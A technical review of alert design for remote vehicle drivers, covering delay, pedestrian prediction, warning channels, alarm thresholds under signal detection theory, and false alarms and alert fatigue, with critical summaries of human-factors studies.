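People can get used to a constant delay if it is short enough. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (2025), 29 students drove a simulated city route, and a delay of 150 ms did not make their driving significantly worse than one of 50 ms. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small effect. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found that people driving a small robot first became significantly slower and less accurate at delays between 200 and 300 ms. Getting used to a delay makes ordinary steering possible, but in an emergency the vehicle still travels extra metres before it responds.

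Drivers adapt much less well when the delay keeps changing. In *Investigating Remote Driving over the LTE Network* (Liu, Kwak and colleagues, 2017), 11 volunteers drove a one-tenth-scale car around a winding track. With a random delay that imitated a 4G network and averaged just under 100 ms, lap times doubled and lane crossings tripled compared with driving without delay. With a constant delay of 358 ms, more than three times as long, lap times were only 1.5 times as high and lane crossings only doubled.

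With the random delay, the drivers couldn't tell whether a command had taken effect or where the car really was. Some began to drive a little, then stop and wait. The car was tiny and the bends were unusually sharp, so the effect may not be the same size on a real street, but the explanation probably still applies.

One remedy is to make every delay equally long. The station can hold frames that arrive early so that every frame is the same age when it appears. Prakash and colleagues treated commands similarly. If most commands take 30 ms but 95% arrive within 60 ms, the vehicle holds the early ones until 60 ms after they were sent.

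Buffering steering commands so that they arrive at regular intervals makes steering more predictable, but it adds delay. Alerts and emergency braking commands should therefore bypass the buffer, since they don't need regular intervals. The time budget also has to allow for nearly the longest delay the network produces, because an alert timed for the median delay would come too late about half the time.

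### Forecasting where a pedestrian will go

The person stepped out 1.5 s ahead of the car, but the driver needed 2.6 s of warning, so any alert triggered by the step would have come too late. To give enough warning, the software would have to predict the step 1.1 s before it happened.

The software first tracks the pedestrian over several frames to estimate position, speed and direction. The simplest forecast extends that movement in a straight line. More elaborate forecasts also account for the kerb, a nearby crossing, the traffic lights, or which way the person is facing, and give several possible paths with a probability for each. The software then compares the forecast with the car's predicted path and raises an alert if the car and the pedestrian are likely to be in the same place at the same time.

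The software's errors grow the further ahead it predicts. If its estimate of a pedestrian's walking speed is off by 0.3 m/s, the predicted position is off by 0.45 m after 1.5 s and by 0.8 m after 2.6 s. That error can change whether the software places the person on the kerb or in the lane. Pedestrians also change their minds, which is a larger problem because they can stop within a step or two.

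At a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s, the person in the example is about 1.5 m from the kerb when the alert has to sound. Someone who is walking up to the kerb to wait for a gap may look the same at that point. If the software raises an alert for both, every person who stops and waits causes a false alarm. Delaying the alert until a foot leaves the kerb would avoid most of these false alarms but leave the driver too little time. Facing direction and traffic lights can help to separate the two cases, but not reliably, since people also step out while looking at the car or against a red light.

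The other way to reduce these false alarms is to shorten the forecast the warning requires. Cutting the total delay from 0.5 s to 0.1 s shortens the forecast by 0.4 s. Slowing down shortens it more. With the original delay and reaction time, the driver needs a time to collision of 2.6 s at 35 mph but only 1.8 s at 20 km/h (12 mph). *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) describes a self-driving Toyota Prius built to mix with pedestrians and cyclists, with a remote operator who can take over. Its developers intend it only for low-speed places such as car parks and traffic-calmed streets.

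## Choosing how the remote driver is warned

The driver's reaction time is usually longer than the network delay, and it depends partly on how the alert reaches them. A remote station can draw marks on the video, play a sound from one side, shake the seat or push on the steering wheel. It can also continuously show the car's predicted movement, so the driver can see a problem developing before any alarm sounds.

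### Sight, sound and touch in one experiment

*Multimodal Warnings in Remote Operation* (Kallioniemi, Burova and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these channels. Twenty-four people, 17 of them with truck licences, drove a simulated armoured personnel carrier along a forest road at about 40 km/h. The hazard was slippery ground, which sometimes looked muddy and sometimes looked like the rest of the road. The station warned them with an animated icon, a sound, a vibration under the chair, or a combination of these. The researchers checked whether drivers eased off the accelerator within two seconds of starting to slip.

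Without a warning, the chance that a driver eased off was 29%. It rose to 41% with vibration alone, 45% with the sound or the icon alone, and 58% with all three. With two of the three, it was between 43% and 49%, hardly better than with one, although the estimates for combinations are very uncertain.

In interviews, 58% of drivers disliked the sound and only 4% disliked the vibration, yet the sound changed their driving at least as much as the vibration did. Kallioniemi and colleagues recommend combining a visual warning with vibration and adding sound only in the most urgent cases. This seems sensible, because an unpleasant sound matters less if drivers rarely hear it. But the experiment included no pedestrians or lane drift, and the drivers knew before each run which warnings to expect.

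### What each channel can do

**Marks on the video** can show exactly where a hazard is. For lane drift, the station can colour the part of the lane edge that the car is about to cross. It can also outline a pedestrian, which helps most when the light is poor or compression has blurred the picture. An outline is safer than a filled shape, which could hide a child behind the marked person. However, the driver has to be looking at the right screen, and too many marks make the picture harder to search. Marks may also distract the driver from hazards that the software has missed.

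Delay can put a mark in the wrong place. A detector's message is much smaller than a video frame and may reach the station first. If the station draws the mark on whatever frame is showing, the two might be a tenth of a second apart. A pedestrian walks only about 14 cm in that time, but a car taking a corner of 10 m radius at 10 mph turns about 2.6 degrees. At a distance of 15 m, that turn shifts the mark by almost 0.7 m, enough to outline a lamp post instead of the person beside it. To prevent this, the system can record when the camera captured each frame and draw each mark only on the frame it belongs to.

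Even a correctly matched outline shows where the person was a moment ago. If the station drew it where the software predicts the person is now, the driver would see an empty outline on the road. It's better to keep the outline on the visible person and time the alert to allow for the delay.

**Directional sound** works wherever the driver is looking. A loudspeaker on the same side as the hazard can make them turn to the correct screen, for example when a pedestrian is at the edge of the view. For lane drift, the side of the sound can indicate which line the car is approaching. People often confuse sounds in front with sounds behind, so the station should only use direction to distinguish left from right. A loud alarm may startle the driver into braking too hard, which Vay's drivers already tended to do. Kallioniemi and colleagues used a single loudspeaker, so their results don't show how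 much direction helps.

**Vibration** suits lane drift warnings because it can come from one side of the seat, a little like driving over a rumble strip. Other people in the control room don't hear it. It works poorly for pointing out a pedestrian, since at best the driver learns which side the person is on. In simulators of ordinary and self-driving cars, people have reacted faster to vibration than to visual warnings but more slowly than to sound.

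One of Kallioniemi's participants liked the vibration but thought it would be hard to tell apart from the normal shaking of a vehicle. The chair in that experiment also imitated the vehicle's vibration, which may have made the warning less noticeable. A remote station with a still seat doesn't have this problem unless the company adds motion to make the driving feel more realistic.

**Force in the steering wheel** can guide the driver's hands. If the car is about to cross the line on its left, a light push to the right both warns the driver and starts the correction. But the driver may follow a wrong push. If the station calculates the push from an old position, the push may also continue after the driver has corrected the drift and could make them steer too far. When a pedestrian is in the way, braking is usually the right response, and a push away from the person could send the car into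 oncoming traffic. Kallioniemi and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to support remote drivers this way but did not test it. A company building its first alert system could reasonably leave steering force out.

### Predictive displays and corridors

A predictive display shows the driver where the car is now, even though the video is slightly delayed. The station multiplies the car's speed by the delay to find how far it has travelled since the camera captured the picture, then draws a shape at that point. The simplest version assumes the car keeps the same speed and direction. A better one includes the driver's latest steering and braking commands, whose effects are not yet visible in the video.

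A predictive corridor also shows the space the car needs for an emergency stop. *The Predictive Corridor* (Graf, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2020) combines the predictive display with an older idea, the free corridor. The station calculates a full-braking path from the car's speed, the grip of the road and the curve of the turn, and draws it as a strip as wide as the car, starting from the car's predicted position. If the connection fails, the car follows this path and stops. A driver who keeps the strip clear of people and vehicles therefore leaves the car room to stop, unless something moves into it.

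Graf and colleagues tested the corridor on 32 people in a driving simulator with a constant delay of 400 ms, a speed limit of 15 km/h and no other traffic. The participants changed lanes between cones and made emergency stops, five times each with the corridor and five times without. With the corridor, they hit 0.74 fewer cones on average, stopped 0.56 m farther from the stop line and reported slightly less workload.

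The evidence that the corridor reduced cone collisions is weak, because the result is statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that the corridor could not have made the driving worse. Graf and colleagues also found a 0.16 m difference in how far people strayed from the ideal path on the second lane change, but they don't state whether people strayed more or less with the corridor.

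The corridor also allowed only 115 ms for the driver to react and press the brake. That might be enough for a driver who is already about to brake, but not for one surprised by a pedestrian. At 35 mph, a driver who takes a full second travels almost 14 m farther before braking. A company that uses a corridor should either calculate it with a realistic reaction time or train drivers not to treat everything beyond its end as safe.

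Predictive displays may help little when the delay is short and steady. The 29 students in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* also drove their simulated city route with a predictive display at a 150 ms delay. The display did not significantly improve driving times or workload, and three people crashed at 150 ms both with and without it. The students still rated its usefulness at 3.7 out of 5.

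When the students turned left across traffic, their peak braking was 2.2 times as strong with the display as it had been at 50 ms without it. When a vehicle ahead stopped suddenly, it was 1.45 times as strong. They braked less hard with the display when the vehicle ahead stopped and then crept forward. The researchers made about 48 such comparisons, so two or three might be significant by chance, but the two increases are strong enough to make chance a less likely explanation.

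The left-turn result may be due to the predicted shape disappearing while the car stands still, because speed times delay is then zero. The shape reappears in front of the car as the driver pulls out, which may make the car seem closer to the oncoming traffic than the driver intended. Showing a faint outline at the front bumper while the car waits might avoid surprising the driver.

The same paper reviews earlier experiments, which mostly found larger benefits at longer delays. In one with a 500 ms delay, drivers slowed by 30% without a predictive display but only 9% with one. In another, 57 people manoeuvred a real vehicle with a 700 ms delay and did 20% better with the display. Prakash and colleagues found an improvement even at 70 to 150 ms, but their delay varied and only five people took part. A predictive display would probably be worth adding to a car like the one in Luxembourg, with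 its half-second delay, but the case for adding one is weaker at a steady 150 ms.

Unlike an alarm, these displays are always on. They have no threshold, so they don't cause false alarms in the usual sense, and the driver can use them to make small corrections before an error becomes serious. But they don't draw the driver's attention when something is wrong. Vay's trainees had the car's predicted path on the screen during all 183 takeovers. Nobody knows how many other errors the path prevented, but it didn't prevent enough to make alarms unnecessary.

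### Adding a view from above

A bird's-eye view, another continuous aid, could help a driver judge where the car's corners are, which is difficult through a forward camera. Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, tested this with 18 people, mostly students, who drove a real car-sized vehicle around a 40 m course in a car park. They used a radio controller and a single 24-inch screen. They drove once with cameras only, once with lidar points seen from above, and once with a front camera and a top-down lidar view. All three versions showed the predicted path.

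| View | Usability (higher is better) | Workload (lower is better) | Time | Collisions | Distance from stop line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 64.7 | 42.7 | 149 s | 1.5 | 45 cm |
| Lidar from above | 51.1 | 48.0 | 168 s | 1.9 | 28 cm |
| Camera and lidar | 77.9 | 34.6 | 144 s | 1.6 | 27 cm |

The combined view scored best on most measures, but it was significantly better than cameras alone only in usability. The paper's abstract also claims a significant advantage over cameras in workload and time, but the detailed results don't support this. Drivers using only cameras had the fewest collisions, though the differences were not significant. The more accurate stops are plausible because a view from above shows the gap between the bumper and the line, but the paper doesn't report a significant difference in stopping accuracy.

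This test has limited value for choosing alerts because it included no alarms or moving pedestrians, and Kuczma and colleagues did not measure the total delay. They also removed lidar points within 20 cm of the ground to keep the picture simple. That probably removed lane markings and most kerbs, which a driver needs to see to stay in the lane. A view from above intended for slow turns should add the lane edges from a map.

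### Grading the urgency

An alert can become stronger as the danger gets closer. Kallioniemi and colleagues used a mild warning when the system detected slippery ground ahead and a harsher one when the wheels slipped. They didn't analyse the two levels separately, so their experiment doesn't show whether the early warning helped.

A system for remote driving could have three levels:

- **Notice** is a silent mark on the video. It means that something may soon require a response.
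- **Caution** adds a soft sound or a vibration. It means that the driver should respond now but still has time to do so gently.
- **Act now** adds a sharp, repeated sound. It means that the driver must brake hard or correct the steering immediately.

The driver needs enough time to respond to a caution before the next level begins. Suppose the total delay is 0.3 s and the driver takes 1.5 s to react. At 35 mph, a gentle stop at 2.5 m/s² requires a time to collision of 4.9 s, and a hard stop at 6 m/s² requires 3.1 s. If these times trigger the caution and the urgent alert, the gap between them in seconds is:

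speed ÷ 5 − speed ÷ 12

with the speed in metres per second. At 35 mph the gap is 1.8 s, just enough for the driver to react to the caution and for the car to start braking. At 12 mph it is only 0.6 s, so the urgent alert would sound while the driver was still moving their foot to the brake. An earlier caution would leave more time, but it would depend on a longer and less reliable forecast. At low speeds, a silent notice followed by a single audible alert is probably better.

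Not every hazard will go through all the levels. If someone steps out from behind a parked van, the system should start with the most urgent level.

### What a pedestrian alert must convey

The driver needs to know where the person is, how soon the car will reach them and what to do. An outline on the video shows the person's exact position, and a sound from the left or right tells the driver which side to look at. The colour of the outline and the speed at which the sound repeats can indicate how soon the car will reach the person. A numerical countdown would be more precise, but the driver would have to read it instead of watching the person.

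The instruction should almost always be to brake, because to recommend steering, the software would also need to know that the space beside the car is free and will stay free. To help the driver judge how hard to brake, the station can mark where the car will stop at the current braking rate, much like the box that one of Vay's drivers lined up with the stop line. If the mark lies beyond the pedestrian, the driver needs to brake harder.

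Spoken warnings are too slow for the urgent level. Saying "pedestrian on the left" takes more than a second, and at 35 mph the car travels more than 16 m in that time. Speech works better during training or for messages about a weakening connection.

All the channels should also indicate the same direction. If the person is on the left, the outline, the sound and any text should all point left. Kallioniemi and colleagues cite an experiment with 12 combinations of directional cues, in which adding channels sometimes made people less accurate.

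### British guidance on workstations

BSI, the British standards body, offers a free guide to these issues, *Human factors for remote operation of vehicles* (BSI Flex 1887). Researchers from Coventry University (2024) were technical authors of the first version. The second version (BSI, 2025) covers selecting and training remote operators, maintaining their competence, designing their workstations and managing their work. It applies only to development testing and advanced trials, so it doesn't cover a commercial service like Vay's.

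The scope of the guidance doesn't mention alerts or say what evidence supports it. Kallioniemi and colleagues noted in 2021 that there was little research on how to convey warnings to remote operators. A company should therefore check whether any recommendation it adopts comes from tests of remote driving or from work on cars, aircraft and other control rooms. Even good general advice about workstations isn't enough to decide when a particular alert should sound.

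### Two example specifications

The examples below cover a car leaving its lane in a slow turn and a pedestrian approaching the kerb. The assumed delay is 0.3 s and the assumed reaction time is 1.5 s. The values are starting points for testing, and nobody has tried these alerts on remote drivers.

The lane alert can use recordings of good turns at the same junction to set a normal range of positions, speeds and steering angles for each point in the turn. The alert begins when the car leaves that range. If the software instead predicted the car's path by holding the current steering angle constant, it would predict a lane departure at every corner, because the wheel is still straight just before a turn.

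The software has very little time to catch the error. If the steering takes effect after 0.4 s, the driver needs a warning 2.2 s before a wheel crosses the line. At 10 mph the car travels almost 10 m in that time, and a right-angle turn with a radius of 10 m is only about 16 m long. To prevent a departure near the end of the turn, the software has to detect the error in roughly the first third. A later alert can only reduce how far the car crosses the line.

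| | Lane drift in a turn below 12 mph | Pedestrian at the kerb, car at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | The predicted path and lane edges stay visible throughout the turn | A thin white outline appears around a person who is within 5 m of the kerb and walking towards it, if the time to collision is 6 s or less |
| **Caution** | The car leaves the normal range for the turn. The lane edge turns amber and the seat vibrates on that side | The forecast puts the person in the car's path and the time to collision is 4.9 s or less. The outline turns amber, the predicted stopping point appears and one soft sound comes from that side |
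| **Act now** | Another road user is in the space the car is about to enter. The lane edge turns red and a sharp sound comes from that side | The person is still heading into the car's path at 3.1 s, or steps into it at any time. The outline turns red, a sharp sound repeats from that side and the seat vibrates |
| **Words on screen** | "Left line" or "Right line", then "Brake" | "Person left" or "Person right", then "Brake" |
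| **Cancellation** | The alert ends when the car's forecast, including commands just sent, has been back in the normal range for 0.3 s, or when the car stops | The sound ends when the driver brakes hard enough to stop before the person. The outline stays until the car has passed or the person has turned away. If the person waits at the kerb, the alert returns to a notice |
| **Unreliable data** | The screen shows "Turn alert off" if the car's position or the map is uncertain | If the picture is too old, the station leaves out the outline but keeps the sound and words |

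The lane alert must keep working while the indicator is on. "Left line" suits both a wide right turn and a cut corner in a left turn, because the driver needs to steer farther right in both cases.

Both alerts also account for commands the driver has just sent. Otherwise, the alarm would continue until the correction appeared in the delayed data, and the driver might steer or brake more than necessary. Graf and colleagues used the driver's latest inputs for the same reason when they predicted the car's position.

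The pedestrian caution will often come late or not at all. When the time to collision is 4.9 s, a pedestrian who will step out with the car 1.5 s away is still nearly 5 m from the kerb. Software could rarely predict from that distance that the person will enter the road, so many alerts will start at the urgent level. If the software can't predict this even when the pedestrian is closer, the urgent alert will also come too late for the driver to stop.

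The lane and pedestrian alerts may start at the same time, for example if the car swings wide towards someone waiting on the corner. The station should then play only the pedestrian sound and leave the lane warning on the screen. Two alarms from different sides would make it harder for the driver to know where to look.

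## Setting the alarm threshold and preventing alert fatigue

Because software often can't tell a pedestrian who will step out from one who will wait at the kerb, someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the station sounds an alert. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones describes the same choice for collision warnings inside cars and notes that frequent unnecessary warnings reduce the driver's trust.

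### Hits, misses and the best threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard way to analyse the choice of alarm threshold. The software turns sensor data into a score, such as the estimated chance that a pedestrian will enter the car's path, and sounds the alert if the score passes the threshold. An alert for a real danger is a hit, and silence during a real danger is a miss. An alert without danger is a false alarm, and silence without danger is a correct rejection.

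Sensitivity is how well the scores separate danger from safety. The usual measure, d′, is the distance between the average score in dangerous situations and the average in safe ones, in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the alert is no better than chance, and at 4 the two sets of scores hardly overlap. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. Getting more hits without more false alarms requires a more sensitive detector, which might mean adding radar or shortening the forecast.

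Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the formula for the best threshold. In terms of costs, it is:

best threshold = (probability of no danger ÷ probability of danger) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The alert threshold here is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the evidence would be if there were danger than if there were none. It depends on how common danger is and on how much worse a false alarm or a miss is than the correct response in the same situation. The alert should need stronger evidence when danger is rare and weaker evidence when a miss would be very harmful.

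A smoke detector is an extreme example of a low alarm threshold. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains that when a needless response does little harm and a missed danger could be catastrophic, the best setting produces many false alarms. Designers of safety equipment tend to follow this reasoning. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the large number of false alarms in most safety-related workplaces to thresholds set very low to avoid misses. But a false alarm on the road does more harm than one from a smoke detector, because the driver may look away from a real hazard or brake hard in front of another car.

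### Why most alerts would be false

Hans and Adamy counted only 183 errors in 38,855 minutes of driving by Vay's trainees. That driving divides into about 233,000 ten-second windows, of which roughly one in 1,270 contains an error. An alert that detected 90% of the errors and sounded falsely in only 1% of the other windows would produce about 165 true alerts and 2,330 false ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, would be 6.6%. The driver would hear 3.6 false alerts an hour and one true alert about every four hours.

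For half of the alerts to be real, false alarms would also have to fall to about one every four hours, or from one in 100 windows to roughly one in 1,400.

These figures are rough because some of the 183 errors might have been harmless, and the count leaves out dangers that other road users caused. As drivers gain experience, a larger share of alerts is false because the drivers make fewer errors. Trainees with more than 200 km of experience responded poorly to other road users 20 times in about 428 hours. At that rate, only 1.2% of the same detector's alerts for this error would be real.

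Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) showed analytically in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even if a warning system in an ordinary car has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate, most of its warnings can be false because collisions are so rare.

The table applies the formula to the Vay figures. It assumes that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, which real detectors only approximate. The last column shows how many times worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm for that threshold to be best.

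| Setting | Errors detected | False alarms | Alerts that are real | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 175 of 183 | 11 an hour | 2.4% | 1,000 |
| Threshold in the example | 165 of 183 | 3.6 an hour | 6.6% | 190 |
| High threshold | 114 of 183 | One every 5.7 hours | 50% | 6 |
| More sensitive detector | 165 of 183 | One every 3.9 hours | 50% | 18 |

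The first three rows use the same detector, with a d′ of 3.6. If the company raises the threshold until half of the alerts are real, the detector misses another 51 errors. To reach the same share of real alerts without missing those errors, the company needs a detector with a d′ of about 4.5.

A cost ratio of 6 is hard to defend when the error could kill a pedestrian, but easier to defend when a wheel touches a line on an empty street, which is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each kind of alert. The calculation also assumes that the driver will respond to every alert. If false alarms make drivers slower to respond to real ones, each false alarm does more harm than the calculation assumes, and the best threshold is higher.

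### What real detectors achieve

A detection rate of 90% with 1% false alarms is probably optimistic. For comparison, in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) tried to predict when drivers using driver assistance would take over as they closed in on the vehicle ahead. Their model used speeds, distances and how urgently the gap was closing. They tested it on 308 takeovers and 1,268 episodes in which the assistance stayed on, each lasting up to three seconds.

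| False alarms | Takeovers detected | Detected at least 1 s early |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 33.1% | 19.8% |
| 5.3% | 48.0% | 29.2% |
| 11.6% | 57.8% | 38.3% |

These results correspond to a d′ of about 1.5, far below the 3.6 in the Vay example. The comparison is loose because predicting a person's decision to take over is different from detecting a hazard, and drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger. The last column still matters for remote driving because a warning of less than a second is nearly useless. At the strictest setting, the model gave at least a second's notice for only one takeover in five.

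Wang and Zhou warn that their percentages are not false alarms per hour of driving, because they looked only at moments when the car was closing in on another vehicle. The percentages also depend on the unit counted. With the same setting, they found false alarms in 5.3% of quarter-second intervals but 10.0% of whole episodes. A 1% false-alarm rate means 3.6 false alarms an hour if the software makes a decision every ten seconds, and 36 if it makes one every second. A company buying a detector should therefore ask how many false alarms it gives per hour on roads like those the company's vehicles use.

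Low false alarm rates are possible for some warnings. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) cites a field test in which 66 people drove 49,000 miles with a collision warning that produced 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. The detector in the Vay example would produce about 26 over the same distance, and even the goal of one every four hours would mean nearly 2. City streets are much harder than open roads, though, and Vay's average speed was 13 mph, which raises any count per mile.

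### Crying wolf

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz gave the cry-wolf effect its name. After repeated false alarms, people respond more slowly to an alarm, or less often.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested how 138 students responded to alarms while working on a demanding task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

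Probability matching, or answering alarms only as often as they are true, feels natural but works badly. If 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers three out of four at random is right only 62.5% of the time. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) found that people matched probabilities even when they had money at stake and there was no pattern to find. Many rated the better strategy as superior once someone described it, so explaining an alert's reliability to remote drivers might help a little.

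If remote drivers matched probabilities in the same way, the higher threshold in the Vay example would be much better. At the lower threshold, where 6.6% of alerts are real, drivers would respond to about 11 of the 165 true alerts. At the higher threshold, where half are real, they would respond to 57 of 114, about five times as many, even though the system would detect fewer errors. Real drivers would probably do better at both thresholds, since they can look at the screen to check whether an alert is real.

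### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways in which people depend on alerts, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting while there is no alert. For example, a remote driver shows compliance by braking when the pedestrian alert sounds, and reliance by no longer checking the side screens because it hasn't sounded.

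In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If an alert sounds too often but never misses anything, operators can still fully trust its silence.

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested the effects of false alarms and misses on 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alert and another had a perfect one. A third group's alert caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

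| | No alert | Perfect alert | Alert with false alarms | Alert with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Mean response time, when a true alert sounded | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Students' own sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The alert system that gave false alarms made the students slower and less accurate than having no alert system, even though 56% of its alerts were real. The students still agreed with 93% of its true alerts, so they were not ignoring it, and they also accepted about a third of its false alarms. Dixon and colleagues think the students were double-checking the gauge each time.

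False alarms also reduced reliance. Before any alert sounded, students with the false-alarm system kept the target in place less well than those with the perfect system, presumably because they were watching the gauge. They did this even though their alert never missed a failure, possibly because people notice a false alarm immediately and may conclude that the whole system is poor. Misses reduced reliance but did not slow responses when an alert sounded.

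The extra delay would be serious on the road. The false-alarm group took 1.28 s longer to respond to true alerts than the group with a perfect alert, and a car at 35 mph travels 20 m in that time. A remote driver could probably check a pedestrian outline faster than the students could read the gauge, so the extra delay may be shorter in practice. The experiment also had only about eight people in each group.

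Flying a drone is closer to remote driving. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying a simulated drone with an alert for system faults. According to Dixon and colleagues' account of that study, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes towards the fault gauges and away from their other tasks. The equivalent for a remote driver would be watching the kerb too closely and the car ahead too little. The study was too small to settle whether compliance and reliance are independent.

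### False alarms that drivers can understand

Some false alarms do much less damage than others. Lees and Lee had 64 people drive a simulator for about 27 minutes, half of them while doing a distracting task on a touchscreen. One group had no collision warning and another had a perfect one. The other two groups each heard 17 alarms, only five of which required action. The remaining 12 came at random for one group, while for the other they followed a visible event, such as a vehicle parking, that turned out to need no response. Lees and Lee call this second kind "unnecessary" alarms, but they are also false alarms under the definition used here for remote driving.

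Drivers braked for 82% of the understandable alarms and 35% of the random ones. They rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 with the understandable alarms, 3.3 with the perfect system and 2.5 with the random alarms. When a real hazard developed gradually, the drivers who had heard understandable alarms braked more often than any other group, including the one with the perfect system. In the one emergency that developed quickly, the type of warning made no significant difference.

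An alert with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. The 12 understandable alarms came at a rate of about 27 an hour, more than seven times the rate in the Vay example. But people may tolerate alarms for half an hour that would irritate them over a working week, and Lees and Lee expect annoyance to grow with longer use. Frequent braking for harmless events also causes problems when other cars are following.

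A remote driver may understand fewer alarms than a driver in the car would. If the vehicle's radar detects a cyclist who is outside the camera view or hidden by video compression, the alert will seem random even though it is correct. The station should therefore show what triggered each alert, with an outline if the object is visible and a marker at the edge of the screen if it isn't.

Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed licensed drivers short dashcam clips and played three beeps as a warning. In their first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and 46 people had to report which side it was on. There were no false alarms, but a fifth of the clips in the warning session had no beeps. People responded faster with beeps than without, even when the beeps came 100 ms after the hazard began, and were fastest when the beeps came 500 ms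 before it.

In the second experiment, half of the clips had no hazard. For one group of drivers, 80% of the beeps accompanied a real hazard, and for the other group 50% did. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them, and a statistical analysis supported the conclusion that the beeps had no benefit.

One reason not to apply this result too strictly is that the 48 participants were young, had nothing else to do and found most hazards without help, so the beeps had little room to improve their performance. Song and Wolfe also point to simulator studies in which warnings still made drivers brake sooner even though more than 20% were false alarms. They suggest that the number of false alarms may explain some of the difference between studies, because several earlier experiments had eight or fewer and theirs had at least 20. At 3.6 false alarms an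 hour, a remote driver would reach 20 before the end of the first day.

### Drivers who switch warnings off

Many drivers of ordinary cars turn off lane warnings when they can, though they are evidently willing to keep some other warnings. *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* reports that when researchers checked cars brought in for servicing in 2016, lane systems were on in only 51% of 983 vehicles, while front crash prevention was on in 93%. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* explains that lane alerts can sound fairly often in normal driving without imminent danger, and that beeps seem to annoy people more than vibrations.

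Fewer drivers were turning lane systems off by the time of a later survey, *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2025). IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* reports that the systems were on in 87% of nearly 2,400 vehicles. The institute credits less annoying designs, including more use of vibration. Speed warnings support that explanation, since visual ones were on in 70% of the vehicles and audible ones in 14%, according to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Study*.

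Some of the increase may be because newer systems are harder to turn off. Even in the 2016 survey, 86% of Volvo XC90s had active lane keeping switched on, and their drivers had to go through several menu steps to disable it. Drivers may also ignore warnings that they leave on.

In a remote station, the employer can remove the off switch for alerts. An annoyed driver can still turn down the volume or start ignoring the alerts, and the settings won't show that a driver is ignoring them. A button for reporting bad alerts would give drivers a better option and give the company a record of those alerts.

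### Fatigue, tiredness and reasonable distrust

A slow response to an alert can have several causes, and they need different treatment. Rest helps when the cause is tiredness. A tired driver also reacts late to hazards they spot without an alert, and tends to get worse as the shift goes on.

Alert fatigue comes from exposure to alerts that needed no action. A remote driver with alert fatigue may react promptly to a cyclist they notice themselves but slowly to an alert sound for a pedestrian, even when well rested at the start of a shift. Reducing false alarms would help with this in a way that a longer break probably wouldn't.

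Reasonable distrust can look the same in a log. In the Vay example, an alert raises the chance of an error from one in 1,270 to one in 15. Douer and Meyer explain that a person should use this new probability in the same formula, so they need less evidence to act after an alert than before it, but usually still some. If the alert is for a possible lane departure at walking pace, the driver should take a quick look before steering. If it is for a person in the road, the driver should brake before checking, provided that failing to brake would be more than about 14 times as bad as braking for nothing. It very likely would be, unless another vehicle is close behind.

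A company can tell distrust from fatigue by comparing a driver's responses to different alerts. A driver who checks before obeying an unreliable lane alert but brakes at once for a reliable pedestrian alert is behaving sensibly. If the driver also ignores the pedestrian alert, or no longer looks at the screen when the lane alert sounds, the unreliable alert has damaged responses that the company needs. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment fell between these two cases. It was sensible for them to check when 44% of the alerts were false, but they had no similar reason to watch the gauge when no alert sounded. Telling drivers to obey every alert would not fix distrust or fatigue while most alerts are wrong.

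### Reducing false alarms

Context filters use information about the place and situation to hold back alerts that are probably wrong. For example, the software might require stronger evidence before it alerts the operator to a pedestrian standing at a crossing with a red signal, or to people waiting near the kerb at a bus stop. Filters can work well if a few places cause most of the false alarms. But if a filter removed 80% of the false alarms in the Vay example and lost 5% of the true alerts, about 157 true and 466 false alerts would remain, so about three out of four would still be wrong.

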